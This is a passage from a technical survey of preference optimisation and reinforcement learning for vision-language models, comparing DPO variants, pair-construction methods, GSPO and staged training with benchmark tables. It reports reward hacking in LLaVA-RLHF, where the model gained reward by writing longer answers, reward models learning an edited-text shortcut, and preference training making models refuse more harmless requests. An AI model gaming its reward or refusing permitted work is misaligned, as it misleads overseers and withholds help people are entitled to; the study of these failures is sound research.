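| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 |
| VLFeedback | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 |
| POVID | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 |
| RLHF-V | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 |

The RLHF-V pairs reduced hallucination most but lowered helpfulness by nearly nine points. The other two sets of pairs reduced hallucination less and barely affected helpfulness. A developer who saw only the RLHF-V run might blame DPO for a drop that comes mostly from the choice of pairs.

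Amirloo and colleagues also found that the choice of data can determine whether training is stable. When they trained a reward model on POVID and used it for reinforcement learning, the main model's answers collapsed. With a reward model trained on VLFeedback, which is larger and more varied, the same algorithms ran without collapse.

Researchers who blame the data point to two main faults. The answers may be too unlike the model's own, or the labels may reward something other than accuracy.

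### Why DPO struggles with unlikely answers

Under DPO's optimal policy, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose the reference model is e⁶⁰ times as likely to write its usual answer as a corrected one, a difference of only 0.3 in log-probability per token over 200 tokens. With β at 0.1, the corrected answer needs a reward higher by 6 to become equally likely, so raters would have to prefer it 99.75% of the time.

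Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO can never teach an answer whose probability under the reference model is close to zero, because the KL penalty would become infinite. This is too strong. Language models normally give every text some probability, so a low probability makes an answer harder to teach but doesn't rule it out. Any particular long answer is also very unlikely. A model that assigns 80% to each of 200 tokens gives the whole answer a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, even if it wrote the answer itself.

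Their account of the training process is more convincing. Every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, however unlikely its chosen answer is. Suppose a chosen answer has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −300, and training raises this to −200 while the rejected answer's log-probability stays the same. The margin is now 10 and the weight has fallen to 0.00005, so the pair contributes almost nothing to further training. Yet the typical probability of each token in the chosen answer has risen only from 22% to 37%, and the model will still hardly ever write that answer. Because the weight depends on how far the log-probabilities have moved from their starting values, DPO can almost stop training on an answer long before the model is likely to produce it.

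### OPA-DPO: moving the reference model towards the data

Yang and colleagues' remedy, on-policy alignment (OPA), changes the reference model before DPO begins. The model first answers questions about images. GPT-4V then scores each sentence for hallucination and corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. The team fine-tunes the model on these corrections and on existing good answers to the same questions. The fine-tuned model becomes both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, so the corrected answers are no longer so unlikely under it.

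The preference stage trains the model to favour the good answers and the corrections over its original answers, with more weight on sentences that contained errors. The loss also includes an image term and anchors like those of mDPO. Yang and colleagues used 4,800 examples and tested each stage separately on LLaVA-1.5. The table gives the percentage of responses with a hallucination on AMBER and Object HalBench, and the percentage of objects covered on AMBER.

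| Training | AMBER, 7B | Coverage, 7B | Object HalBench, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Coverage, 13B | Object HalBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 |
| Preference stage only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 | 32.7 |
| Both | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 48.3 | 16.3 |

At 7B, coverage is almost the same with and without the fine-tuning stage, so the full method's advantage over preference training alone does not come from mentioning fewer objects. But much of the gain comes from fine-tuning itself, and the full method also trains for longer. The theory would be supported if the two stages together reduced errors more than their separate effects predict. If each stage cut the 7B model's AMBER error rate by the same proportion as it does alone, the combined rate would be 15.1%, and the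 actual rate was 11.6%. By the same calculation, both 13B results support the theory, but the 7B result on Object HalBench does not, because the predicted rate is 11.6% and the actual rate was 13.0%.

Yang and colleagues also looked at 200 heavily corrected answers and found that DPO without the fine-tuning stage barely changed how likely the model was to write them. On the 7B model, fine-tuning shifted predictions on these answers by an average KL divergence of 0.276 per token, compared with only 0.025 for the preference stage that followed and 0.039 for DPO alone. The preference stage makes small adjustments with or without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning brings the model to a point where small adjustments are useful.

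This seems to contradict Pang and colleagues, who found that imitation followed by DPO did worse on grade-school mathematics than either alone. But the model had generated the correct solutions itself, so imitating them could change little. A separate imitation stage may help only when the chosen answers come from another source.

Even after fine-tuning on the answers had dealt with the mismatch in the data, the loss still affected how often the models fell into endless repetition. When Yang and colleagues removed the image term, the share of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions that ended this way rose from 0.6% to 15.7%. Removing the anchors raised it to 6.7%. The 13B model behaved similarly.

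### Where preference pairs come from

The three datasets in the Apple comparison differ in how their pairs were made. For RLHF-V, people corrected the false parts of a model's answer, so the correction is chosen and the original rejected. For POVID, GPT-4V inserted errors into 17,000 answers from an instruction-tuning dataset, and the versions with errors are the rejected ones. VLFeedback, the dataset used to train the model Silkie, contains about 80,000 prompts with answers from 12 models and GPT-4V's ratings of those answers.

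Editing keeps the two answers in a pair similar, but it leaves traces. Amirloo and colleagues trained a reward model based on LLaVA-1.5-7B on POVID and found that it picked the right answer in 99% of unseen POVID pairs but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs. A reward model trained on RLHF-V scored 86% on RLHF-V pairs and 12% on POVID pairs. Guessing would give 50%. They suspect that both models had learned to recognise edited text, which is always rejected in POVID and always chosen in RLHF-V. DPO's implicit reward could learn the same shortcut.

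Ratings avoid this shortcut, but a judge may favour a particular style. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) compared VLFeedback answers of similar length and found 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be", in the preferred ones. After DPO on these ratings, LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before.

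RLAIF-V samples both answers from the model being trained. A stronger model splits each answer into claims and checks each one, and the answer with fewer false claims becomes the preferred one. Yang and colleagues regard this as the best of the earlier approaches because both answers are on-policy. In their tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, RLAIF-V cut the AMBER hallucination rate from 34.7% to 16.2%, while POVID left it at 34.3%. In their view, the method's weakness is that the comparison cannot correct an error that both answers share.

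Chosen answers from a stronger model are not necessarily better for training. Amirloo and colleagues built two sets of 5,000 pairs, one with chosen answers from GPT-4V and the other from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one in training. GPT-4 wrote the rejected answers by corrupting the chosen ones. The hallucination scores were almost equal (3.02 and 3.01), and the LLaVA answers gave the better LLaVA-Bench score (88.6 against 86.8). LLaVA-1.5's answers may have been closer to what the model in training, its successor, would write, but the study did not measure this.

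### MMPR and DropoutNTP

MMPR, the dataset built for MPO, has about 2.5 million pairs with checkable answers and 750,000 without. Its questions cover science, charts, mathematics, text in images, documents and everyday photographs. For the checkable questions, Wang, Chen and colleagues sampled several solutions from InternVL2 models and paired those that reached the known answer with those that did not. They did not use this method for documents or general questions about photographs, because the known answer may be a single word and a simple check would reject a correct synonym or full sentence.

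For open-ended questions they used dropout next-token prediction (DropoutNTP). An InternVL2 model writes an answer while looking at the image, and this becomes the chosen answer. The team then deletes the second half and has a model complete the text without the image:

chosen = first half + ending written with the image

rejected = first half + ending written without the image.

The chosen answer may also contain mistakes, but the method assumes only that the ending written without the image contains more. The terms for the shared first half cancel in the DPO loss, so the training signal comes only from the endings. The rejected ending is close to what the model would write from language habits alone, so training against it targets those habits directly.

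If the first half of an answer contained little about the picture, the model would have to guess wildly in the second, and the pair would be too easy. The team therefore made many answers begin with a description of the image or with relevant background knowledge. For questions from M3CoT, the method used 571 tokens to produce a pair, compared with 993 for claim-by-claim checking.

In MMPR, rejected answers are longer on average than chosen ones for checkable questions (351 tokens against 300) and shorter for open-ended ones (171 against 211). A model therefore cannot fit the whole dataset just by writing longer or shorter answers to all questions, though it could learn to write shorter answers to checkable questions and longer answers to open-ended ones.

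Amirloo and colleagues developed a similar method, bias-driven hallucination sampling, which hides most of the image from the language model by blocking attention to image tokens. The model departs from the chosen answer at a random point in each sentence, then returns to the original text before starting the next. If the result means nearly the same as the chosen answer, the model tries again. Adding noise to the image instead tended to produce answers about how blurry the picture was, and these would be easy to reject for the wrong reason.

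With 5,000 of these pairs, LLaVA 1.6-7B's LLaVA-Bench score rose from 80.9 to 86.3, but its score on the modified MMHal-Bench fell from 2.75 to 2.71. Generating new rejected answers during training raised that score to 2.99. This suggests that rejected answers become less useful as training makes the model less like the version that generated them.

### Reweighting noisy and difficult pairs

Some methods keep the pairs but change how much each one counts. NaPO (noise-aware preference optimisation), published in 2025, assumes that automatic labelling produces some wrong labels. Let p = σ(margin) be the probability that the model gives to the dataset's verdict. NaPO replaces DPO's −log p with

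L = (1 − p^q) / q,

where q lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the estimated noise. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes DPO's. At q = 1 it becomes 1 − p, which is much less sensitive to wrong labels. The gradient weight is p^q times DPO's. If the model strongly disagrees with a label, so that p is 0.01, setting q to 0.5 cuts the pair's influence to a tenth.

DAMA (data- and model-aware DPO), which Lu, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses DPO's tendency to overfit pairs that are easy to tell apart and to learn too little from difficult ones. It adjusts β according to how hard the data are and how the model is currently responding to them. DA-DPO, a related method, estimates difficulty from CLIP's image-text similarity and from the probabilities that a pretrained vision-language model gives the answers, then weights the pairs accordingly.

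Reducing the influence of noisy labels can conflict with emphasising difficult pairs. When a model's ranking of a pair disagrees with the label, the label may be wrong, or the pair may be difficult and valuable. NaPO gives such a pair less influence, while a method that favours difficult pairs may give it more. The margin alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so the success of reweighting depends on how accurately it estimates noise or difficulty.

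### Self-generated pairs and rubric scores

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model write both answers in a pair from different versions of the same image. For one kind of pair, the researchers use the model's attention to find the relevant region. The chosen answer comes from the original image plus a close-up of that region, and the rejected answer comes from an image with the region partly erased. For the other kind, the rejected answer comes from a noisy image, and the chosen answer comes from a decoding rule that favours tokens whose scores are higher with the clean image than with the noisy one. They then discard pairs that read badly or have too extreme a difference in probability.

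They justify the method by arguing that DPO's gradient vanishes for unlikely answers because such answers have an infinite implicit reward. This version of the argument about unlikely answers is flawed. It cannot be true at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, P²-DPO cut the AMBER hallucination rate from 36.4% to 26.7%, compared with 34.5% for DPO on human corrections from RLHF-V. It also did better on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 24.9% against 29.3%. But P²-DPO changes the loss as well as the pairs, adding a "calibration" term that rewards the chosen answer for being more likely with the close-up than with the region erased. Removing this term from the LLaVA model raised the AMBER rate to 33.1%, only slightly better than DPO on RLHF-V. The full method's rate was 29.3% in this ablation, not 26.7%, so comparisons between the two sets of results are approximate.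 On MMHal-Bench, the new pairs seem to matter more than the calibration term. DPO on RLHF-V scored 2.08, P²-DPO without calibration 2.33 and the full method 2.43.

Labels can also fail when every answer is on-policy. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and compared two ways of turning them into pairs. One used only whether the final answer was correct. The other, rDPO, used a checklist written for each question, with essential points and additional ones. A judging model gives each point 0, 0.5 or 1, and the total is

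reward = Σ (weight of the point × score on the point), with weights from 1 to 3.

A chosen answer must get full credit on the essential points, with at most one partial miss. A rejected answer must fail at least one essential point or partly miss two. The two answers' total scores must also differ by a set amount, and no answer can appear in more than two pairs.

| Labels | AI2D (diagrams) | ChartQA (charts) | M3CoT | Average |
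|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Final answer only | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| Checklist | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

Both sets of pairs came from the same model and were used with the same loss and training recipe. Labelling by final answer lowered scores by more than five points on average, so training on on-policy answers can still make a model worse. Labelling with the checklist improved on the starting model by a much smaller margin, 1.6 points.

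The damage is surprising because DPO alone raised InternVL2-8B's M3CoT score by nearly 16 points when Wang, Chen and colleagues used similar labels on a similar test. InternVL2-8B started at 57.0 and Qwen3-VL at 77.0. A weaker model may have more to gain from learning which answers are correct, while a stronger one may be harmed by pairs that reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

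In a broader test on Huawei's internal benchmark, the checklist method raised the average from 59.5 to 61.0 when the team trained in three rounds and updated the reference model between them. A single round scored 59.3, so good labels did not improve the average without repeated updates.

### Comparing the effect of data with the effect of the loss

To isolate the effect of the rejected answers, Wang, Chen and colleagues kept the prompts and chosen answers from RLAIF-V and replaced only the rejected ones. Before training, 18.4% of InternVL2-8B's responses on Object HalBench contained a hallucination. The rate fell to 7.3% with RLAIF-V's own rejected answers, 7.6% with DropoutNTP, 9.1% and 9.4% with two methods that use corrupted images (SeVa and STIC), and 10.5% with POVID's method. Even POVID's method produced 71% of the largest reduction, so the choice of rejected answers matters, but most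 of the benefit did not depend on it. On MMHal-Bench, DropoutNTP had a slightly lower hallucination rate than RLAIF-V (31.3% against 32.3%), a difference of one question out of 96.

The argument for changing the loss rests partly on experiments with data size. *mDPO* reports that its loss beat DPO on MMHal-Bench at every size tested, and that DPO did not improve steadily with more data. Training with mDPO on 10,000 pairs also raised Bunny-3B's score from 2.11 to 2.96, while DPO on 80,000 pairs from the same source raised Qwen-VL-Chat's from 2.89 to 3.01. *mDPO* interprets the similar final scores as a sign that a proper objective can matter more than the size and diversity of the data, but this comparison changes the model as well as the loss and the data.

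The Apple results partly confirm the finding about dataset size. LLaVA 1.6-7B scored 3.00 on the modified MMHal-Bench after DPO on 5,000 VLFeedback pairs and 2.99 after DPO on all 80,000. But a flat score on one hallucination test can hide gains and losses elsewhere. The extra data raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 83.1 to 90.6 and lowered the POPE score from 86.3 to 81.8.

Amirloo and colleagues then kept DPO's loss but varied whether the answers were written before or during training. In offline runs, they used the existing pairs. In online runs, they kept only the prompts and images, sampled new answers from the model and used the larger LLaVA 1.6-34B to choose between them. In mixed runs, they drew each pair from either source with equal probability.

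| Dataset | Training | MMHal-Bench, judge sees image | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MMVet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.71 | 79.0 | 86.4 | 43.9 |
| POVID | Offline | 3.07 | 78.6 | 88.1 | 40.6 |
| POVID | Online | 2.94 | 82.6 | 86.5 | 43.3 |
| POVID | Mixed | 3.10 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 42.8 |
| RLHF-V | Offline | 3.26 | 70.6 | 83.9 | 37.2 |
| RLHF-V | Online | 3.27 | 79.7 | 85.4 | 41.0 |
| RLHF-V | Mixed | 3.16 | 78.5 | 85.6 | 41.1 |

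Online answers mainly protected abilities other than avoiding hallucination. With RLHF-V's prompts, they prevented the drop on LLaVA-Bench and more than halved the drop on MMVet, while the hallucination score stayed the same. With POVID, offline pairs reduced hallucination more and online pairs improved helpfulness more, so mixing them kept most of both benefits. The gap between the two datasets on LLaVA-Bench shrank from 8.0 points offline to 2.9 online, which suggests that RLHF-V's answers and labels caused more of the damage than its prompts. However, the online runs changed both the source of the answers and the judge, so they do not isolate the effect of on-policy data.

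Liang and colleagues come closest to separating the labels, the source of the answers and the loss. Their labelling method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The method separates features specific to images or to text from shared features, which both can activate. An answer's grounding score is the fraction of its active shared features that the image also activates, and the method labels the higher-scoring answer as chosen. An answer about a bottle should score lower if the picture has no bottle.

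They trained three models on about 10,000 off-policy pairs from VLFeedback, using either these labels or those of a language-model judge. They then repeated the DPO runs with answers sampled from the model being trained. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained a hallucination on Object HalBench.

| Labels and training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
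| No preference training | 52.7 | 50.7 | 27.0 |
| Judge, off-policy DPO | 43.7 | 41.3 | 30.3 |
| Judge, off-policy mDPO | 37.3 | 35.3 | 33.0 |
| Judge, on-policy DPO | 42.3 | 37.0 | 29.3 |
| Grounding score, off-policy DPO | 18.7 | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Grounding score, off-policy mDPO | 30.7 | 27.0 | 28.3 |
| Grounding score, on-policy DPO | 23.0 | 25.3 | 19.3 |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B with off-policy DPO, replacing the judge's labels with labels from the grounding score lowered the rate by 25 points. With the judge's labels, changing the loss to mDPO lowered it by about six points, and switching to on-policy answers lowered it by about one. With the grounding-score labels, however, mDPO raised the rate by 12 points. On InternVL3-8B, mDPO did worse than DPO with either kind of label, and no run with the judge's labels improved on the untrained model.

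Part of the 25-point gain reflects shorter answers. In the off-policy pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the grounding score ranked the shorter answer higher 76% of the time, and the typical difference in length was 52%. The model trained on these labels covered 48.0% of the objects on AMBER, compared with 54.3% after training on the judge's labels. To check whether this explained the result, Liang and colleagues compared the models on 442 images where both had named exactly the same real objects. The hallucination rate was still lower with the grounding score's labels, at 15.8% against 31.7% with the judge's. In the on-policy pairs, the typical difference in length fell to 14%, and training on the grounding score's labels led to fewer hallucinations than training on the judge's, with coverage no lower.

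These experiments show that better labels can greatly improve DPO without changing the loss, and that how much a new loss helps depends on the pairs. The effect of on-policy answers varied. They helped most in the Apple runs on RLHF-V, made little difference to LLaVA-1.5-7B with a judge's labels, and came with a large drop in accuracy when Yu and colleagues labelled them by outcome.

Liang and colleagues did not run mDPO with on-policy pairs. Doing so would help show whether the image term still adds anything when both answers come from the same model and have similar lengths. A fully crossed experiment would test every combination of loss, answer source and label type, including a loss with an imitation term. It would hold the prompts, number of pairs and amount of training constant, and repeat each combination to measure chance variation. It would also need to record repetition and the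 probability of chosen answers, because most of the existing comparisons measure hallucination, which is only indirect evidence about what makes training unstable.

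## Offline preference training as preparation for online reinforcement learning

Offline training takes far less compute than online reinforcement learning but can't improve a model as much. Wang, Gao and colleagues therefore use it in InternVL3.5 only as a first stage before online reinforcement learning, which keeps supplying new answers to train on but can fail in other ways.

### Reward hacking in LLaVA-RLHF

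Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, report the first successful use of RLHF on a vision-language model, which they named LLaVA-RLHF. They paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons, in which crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break ties. They trained a reward model on these choices, then ran PPO on about 72,000 prompts.

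The reward model started as a copy of an SFT model and inherited its weakness at relating text to images. It sometimes missed hallucinations, and the main model learned to score well by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model facts to check answers against, either five captions of the image or three written explanations of the correct answer. They also penalised length and wrong answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

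| Training of the 7B model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| PPO, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
| PPO, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 | 82.7 |
| PPO, 13B reward model with facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |

Without the facts, a larger reward model raised the answers' GPT-4-judged scores on LLaVA-Bench but did not make them more accurate on MMHal-Bench. Adding the facts and penalties improved the MMHal-Bench score. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on that test, so the length penalty may explain part of the gain.

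Sun and colleagues also tried using the reward model offline, to discard between 30% and 70% of LLaVA's instruction data before fine-tuning. This barely changed the scores on LLaVA-Bench, which went from 81.0 to at most 81.8, or on the other tests. The same kind of reward model was much more useful for scoring new answers. They suggest that filtering failed partly because it gave the model no negative feedback about its own hallucinations.

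### Rewards from checked answers

The penalty for wrong multiple-choice answers was a small part of LLaVA-RLHF, but by 2025 rewards of this kind had become central to online training. Text-only models had made large gains in competition mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Such a check needs no reward model, and longer or more confident wording does not raise the score.

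Many questions about images also have checkable answers. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a model for text, images, video and audio whose image training uses four kinds of check:

- matching short text answers
- testing whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent
- comparing the chosen letter in multiple-choice questions
- measuring how far a predicted mouse click lands from its target on a screenshot.

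A smaller part of the reward depends on format. The model gets full credit for writing one block of reasoning and one final answer, and partial credit if it writes extra blocks or answers, so a correct answer with untidy formatting still earns some reward.

Checked rewards do not cover most open-ended descriptions, and a model that guesses the right answer from the question alone receives the same reward as one that uses the image. NVIDIA's developers included a small number of unanswerable questions and mismatched images to teach the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. This penalises guessing in those cases but does not check how the model reached its other answers.

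### How GSPO updates a model

PPO's value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) removes it by sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing their rewards. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps this idea but changes how the update treats individual tokens. InternVL3.5 uses the resulting algorithm, GSPO, in its online stage.

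For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and a checker gives each a reward r. The algorithm then converts the rewards into advantages:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Answers that score above the group average have a positive advantage, and those that score below it have a negative one. All tokens in an answer share its advantage.

Developers usually divide a large batch of answers into several smaller ones and update the model after each. By the later updates, the model differs from the version that wrote the answers. Write μ for that earlier version and N for the number of tokens in the answer. GSPO measures the change with

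s = (π(y|x) / μ(y|x))^(1/N).

This is the geometric mean of the probability ratios of the answer's tokens. Without the exponent 1/N, a change in a few tokens could swing the ratio wildly, and answers of different lengths would need different limits. The model then maximises the group average of

min(s A, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where the clip function replaces any s outside the range with the nearest limit. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues set these limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004.

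Suppose a model writes four answers to a geometry question and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The table shows how GSPO would treat the four answers after some updates on other prompts.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Tokens | Change in log-probability | s | Effect of the next update |
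|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.73 | 200 | +0.04 | 1.0002 | Raises its probability |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 400 | −0.20 | 0.9995 | None, because of clipping |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 100 | +0.05 | 1.0005 | Lowers its probability |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 300 | −0.03 | 0.9999 | Lowers its probability |

The second answer has already fallen below the lower limit, so making it even less likely brings no gain. The third is also outside the range, but it is wrong and has become more likely, so the update still lowers its probability.

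The limits are small but apply per token, so the total change they allow grows with the length of the answer. At the upper limit, a 200-token answer has become about 8% more likely, and a 2,000-token answer more than twice as likely. DPO's loss has no such cut-off, but it always measures change from the same reference model. GSPO replaces μ with every new batch, so its limits move with the model. Wang, Gao and colleagues use GSPO without a reference model, which saves memory but leaves no term that pulls the model back towards its starting point.

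A model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. When a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly, about 81% of groups of four contain only correct answers. Developers therefore remove questions that are too easy or too hard. The InternVL3.5 team kept questions with an accuracy between 0.2 and 0.8. NVIDIA sampled eight answers to each image question and discarded the question if at least 80% were right.

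### Why GSPO may be more stable than GRPO

GRPO computes a ratio for each token and weights the token's gradient by it. If one token in a wrong answer has become ten times as likely, its gradient gets ten times the weight. In GSPO, the same change in a 200-token answer gives every token a weight of about 1.01. Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO's uneven weights add noise that builds up over long answers and can cause a collapse that developers often can't reverse, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings.

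The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts activated for the same answer changed after each update, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed an extra procedure that reused the earlier choice of experts, while GSPO trained stably without it.

The explanation for GSPO's success is less certain than the result. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment that stopped using the ratio s as a weight but still used it to decide which answers to clip. On mathematics problems with a Qwen3 model of the same type, the learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. Clipping whole answers may therefore matter more than weighting them correctly. Both sets of experiments used text-only tasks.

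### Offline and online stages in InternVL3.5

Wang, Gao and colleagues call their two-stage method Cascade RL. It trains the model first with MPO on about 200,000 pairs, then with GSPO on about 70,000 questions, some from the same dataset and others from newer ones. For the 8B model, they compared the full method with each stage alone. Each score is an average over seven tests of multimodal reasoning and mathematics.

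| Training after SFT | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO | about 300 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one pass | about 5,500 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two passes | about 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO | about 5,800 | 60.3 |

MPO achieved almost three-quarters of the gain from one pass of GSPO in about a twentieth of the time. Running MPO before the first pass of GSPO added 3.0 points, while a second pass of GSPO added only 0.9. MPO therefore seems to add something that more GSPO on the same questions does not.

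The gains from MPO and GSPO are close to additive. GSPO added 3.7 points to the SFT model and 4.0 to the MPO model, a difference small enough to be chance in single runs. These results are good evidence that both stages are useful, but only weak evidence that MPO makes the online stage more effective.

Scores after each stage are also available for the other model sizes. The 30B and 241B models use a mixture of experts.

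| Model | After SFT | After MPO | After GSPO | Gain from MPO | Gain from GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.7 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 2B | 38.5 | 41.1 | 50.7 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| 4B | 49.4 | 52.3 | 57.4 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 8B | 53.6 | 56.3 | 60.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 14B | 54.9 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 30B | 52.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 38B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 241B | 60.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

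GSPO added more than MPO at every size except 30B. The gain from MPO generally grew with model size in InternVL3, but it does not in these models. However, scores on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning, fell during the online GSPO stage in five of the eight models, by as much as 4.0 points at 30B.

### Which advantages the experiments measure

Wang, Gao and colleagues claim that Cascade RL is more efficient, reaches a higher ceiling and trains more stably than a single stage.

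The efficiency claim has the best support, since the full method beat two passes of GSPO by 2.1 points in about half the time. But the comparison covers only one model size, and about a third of the lead comes from one test, MathVision. The 300 hours for MPO probably exclude the time needed to generate the answers, because the team reused answers that came with the dataset. Sharing those answers across a model family does save time, but a developer who starts without them would have to generate them first.

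The evidence on the ceiling is weaker. Combining MPO and GSPO produced a higher score than either stage alone, but MPO ran for only one pass, so its score of 56.3 may not be its limit. Repeated rounds with new answers might have raised that score, as they did with Yu and colleagues' checklist method. GSPO also used questions that MPO had not, so part of its advantage may come from the new data.

Stability is the least tested of the three. Wang, Gao and colleagues give two arguments for it. The first is that offline training reduces reward hacking because it separates the collection of answers from the updates. A model trained offline cannot discover a new kind of answer that fools the scorer, but it can still exploit patterns in the fixed labels, as Amirloo and colleagues' reward models seem to have done when they learned to recognise edited text. InternVL3.5's developers report no measurement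 of reward hacking.

The second argument is that stronger models train more stably online, so the gains from MPO should steady the GSPO stage and make the choice of algorithm matter less. The paper presents the greater stability of stronger models as an observation from training, but includes no reward curves, counts of failed runs or rates of repetitive output to support it. Testing whether MPO has the predicted effects would require running several online algorithms and settings from both the SFT model and the MPO model.

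Group-based rewards are one reason to expect this effect. With 16 answers per prompt, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time gets no correct answer in 72% of its groups. If an offline stage raises its success rate to 20%, that share falls to 3%, so far more groups provide a training signal. The benefit should be greatest for small models, which start with the lowest success rates, but the only run of GSPO without MPO used the 8B model.

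*Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, supports the idea that the starting model matters for reinforcement learning. After ordinary SFT on reasoning, the 3B model was verbose and often repeated itself without stopping. Training it instead to match a stronger model's token probabilities reduced the verbosity and made later reinforcement learning more stable. This method used no preference pairs, so developers may be able to get the same benefit without preference training.

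### Preference training after reinforcement learning

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) reversed this order when training Apertus 1.5, an open model family from a group of Swiss institutions. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* reports that they applied reinforcement learning with checked rewards first and DPO afterwards. About 50,000 of the 349,300 reinforcement learning prompts involved images, while all of the roughly 246,000 DPO prompts were text-only.

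The 8B model was trained with online DPO. It wrote 12 answers to each prompt, a judging model scored them for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. The team also applied several kinds of training to the same SFT model to study how well each teaches a model to follow instructions. Multi-IF extends IFEval to conversations with several turns.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
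|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with checked rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO roughly matched reinforcement learning, even though no program checked whether the answers followed the instructions. Offline DPO did much worse. Its lower performance limit here seems to come from training on old answers rather than from comparing answers in pairs. However, the offline pairs also used answers from 24 other models and were compared by a different judge.

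For the 70B model, online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers, so Xu and colleagues ran offline DPO first. Reinforcement learning had already cut this model's average response from 367 tokens to 253. Online DPO uses only answers the model currently writes, so it can do little to lengthen them if all of them are short. Offline pairs from other models can reintroduce longer answers. This is the closest parallel to InternVL3.5's argument, because offline training again prepared a model for online training, although here both stages came after reinforcement learning.

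Preference training also made outputs more stable. The share of degenerate outputs fell from 1.7% to 0.6% in the 8B model and from 10.6% to 3.3% in the 70B model. Offline DPO, by contrast, made InternVL2-8B's outputs less stable. However, preference training lowered the 70B model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 75.2 to 66.7, and made both the 8B and 70B models refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

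The comparison of Apertus 1.5 before and after each stage covers only text benchmarks, so the effect of text-only preference training on answers about images is unknown. Some improvements, such as stopping when the answer is complete, could carry over to questions about images. But text-only pairs cannot teach a model to check its answer against an image, and they might strengthen the language patterns that lead to hallucination.

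### The order of stages in other models of 2026

Mistral also puts preference training last. Its Ministral 3 reasoning models go through SFT, GRPO and then online DPO, while its instruction-following models skip GRPO. In the online DPO stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and a text-based reward model estimates the probability p that the first is better. Instead of declaring a winner, the loss counts both verdicts:

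L = p L(first preferred) + (1 − p) L(second preferred).

If p is 0.6, the loss starts to rise once the margin for the first answer passes a small value, so training on an uncertain verdict does not keep widening the margin, as it can under ordinary DPO.

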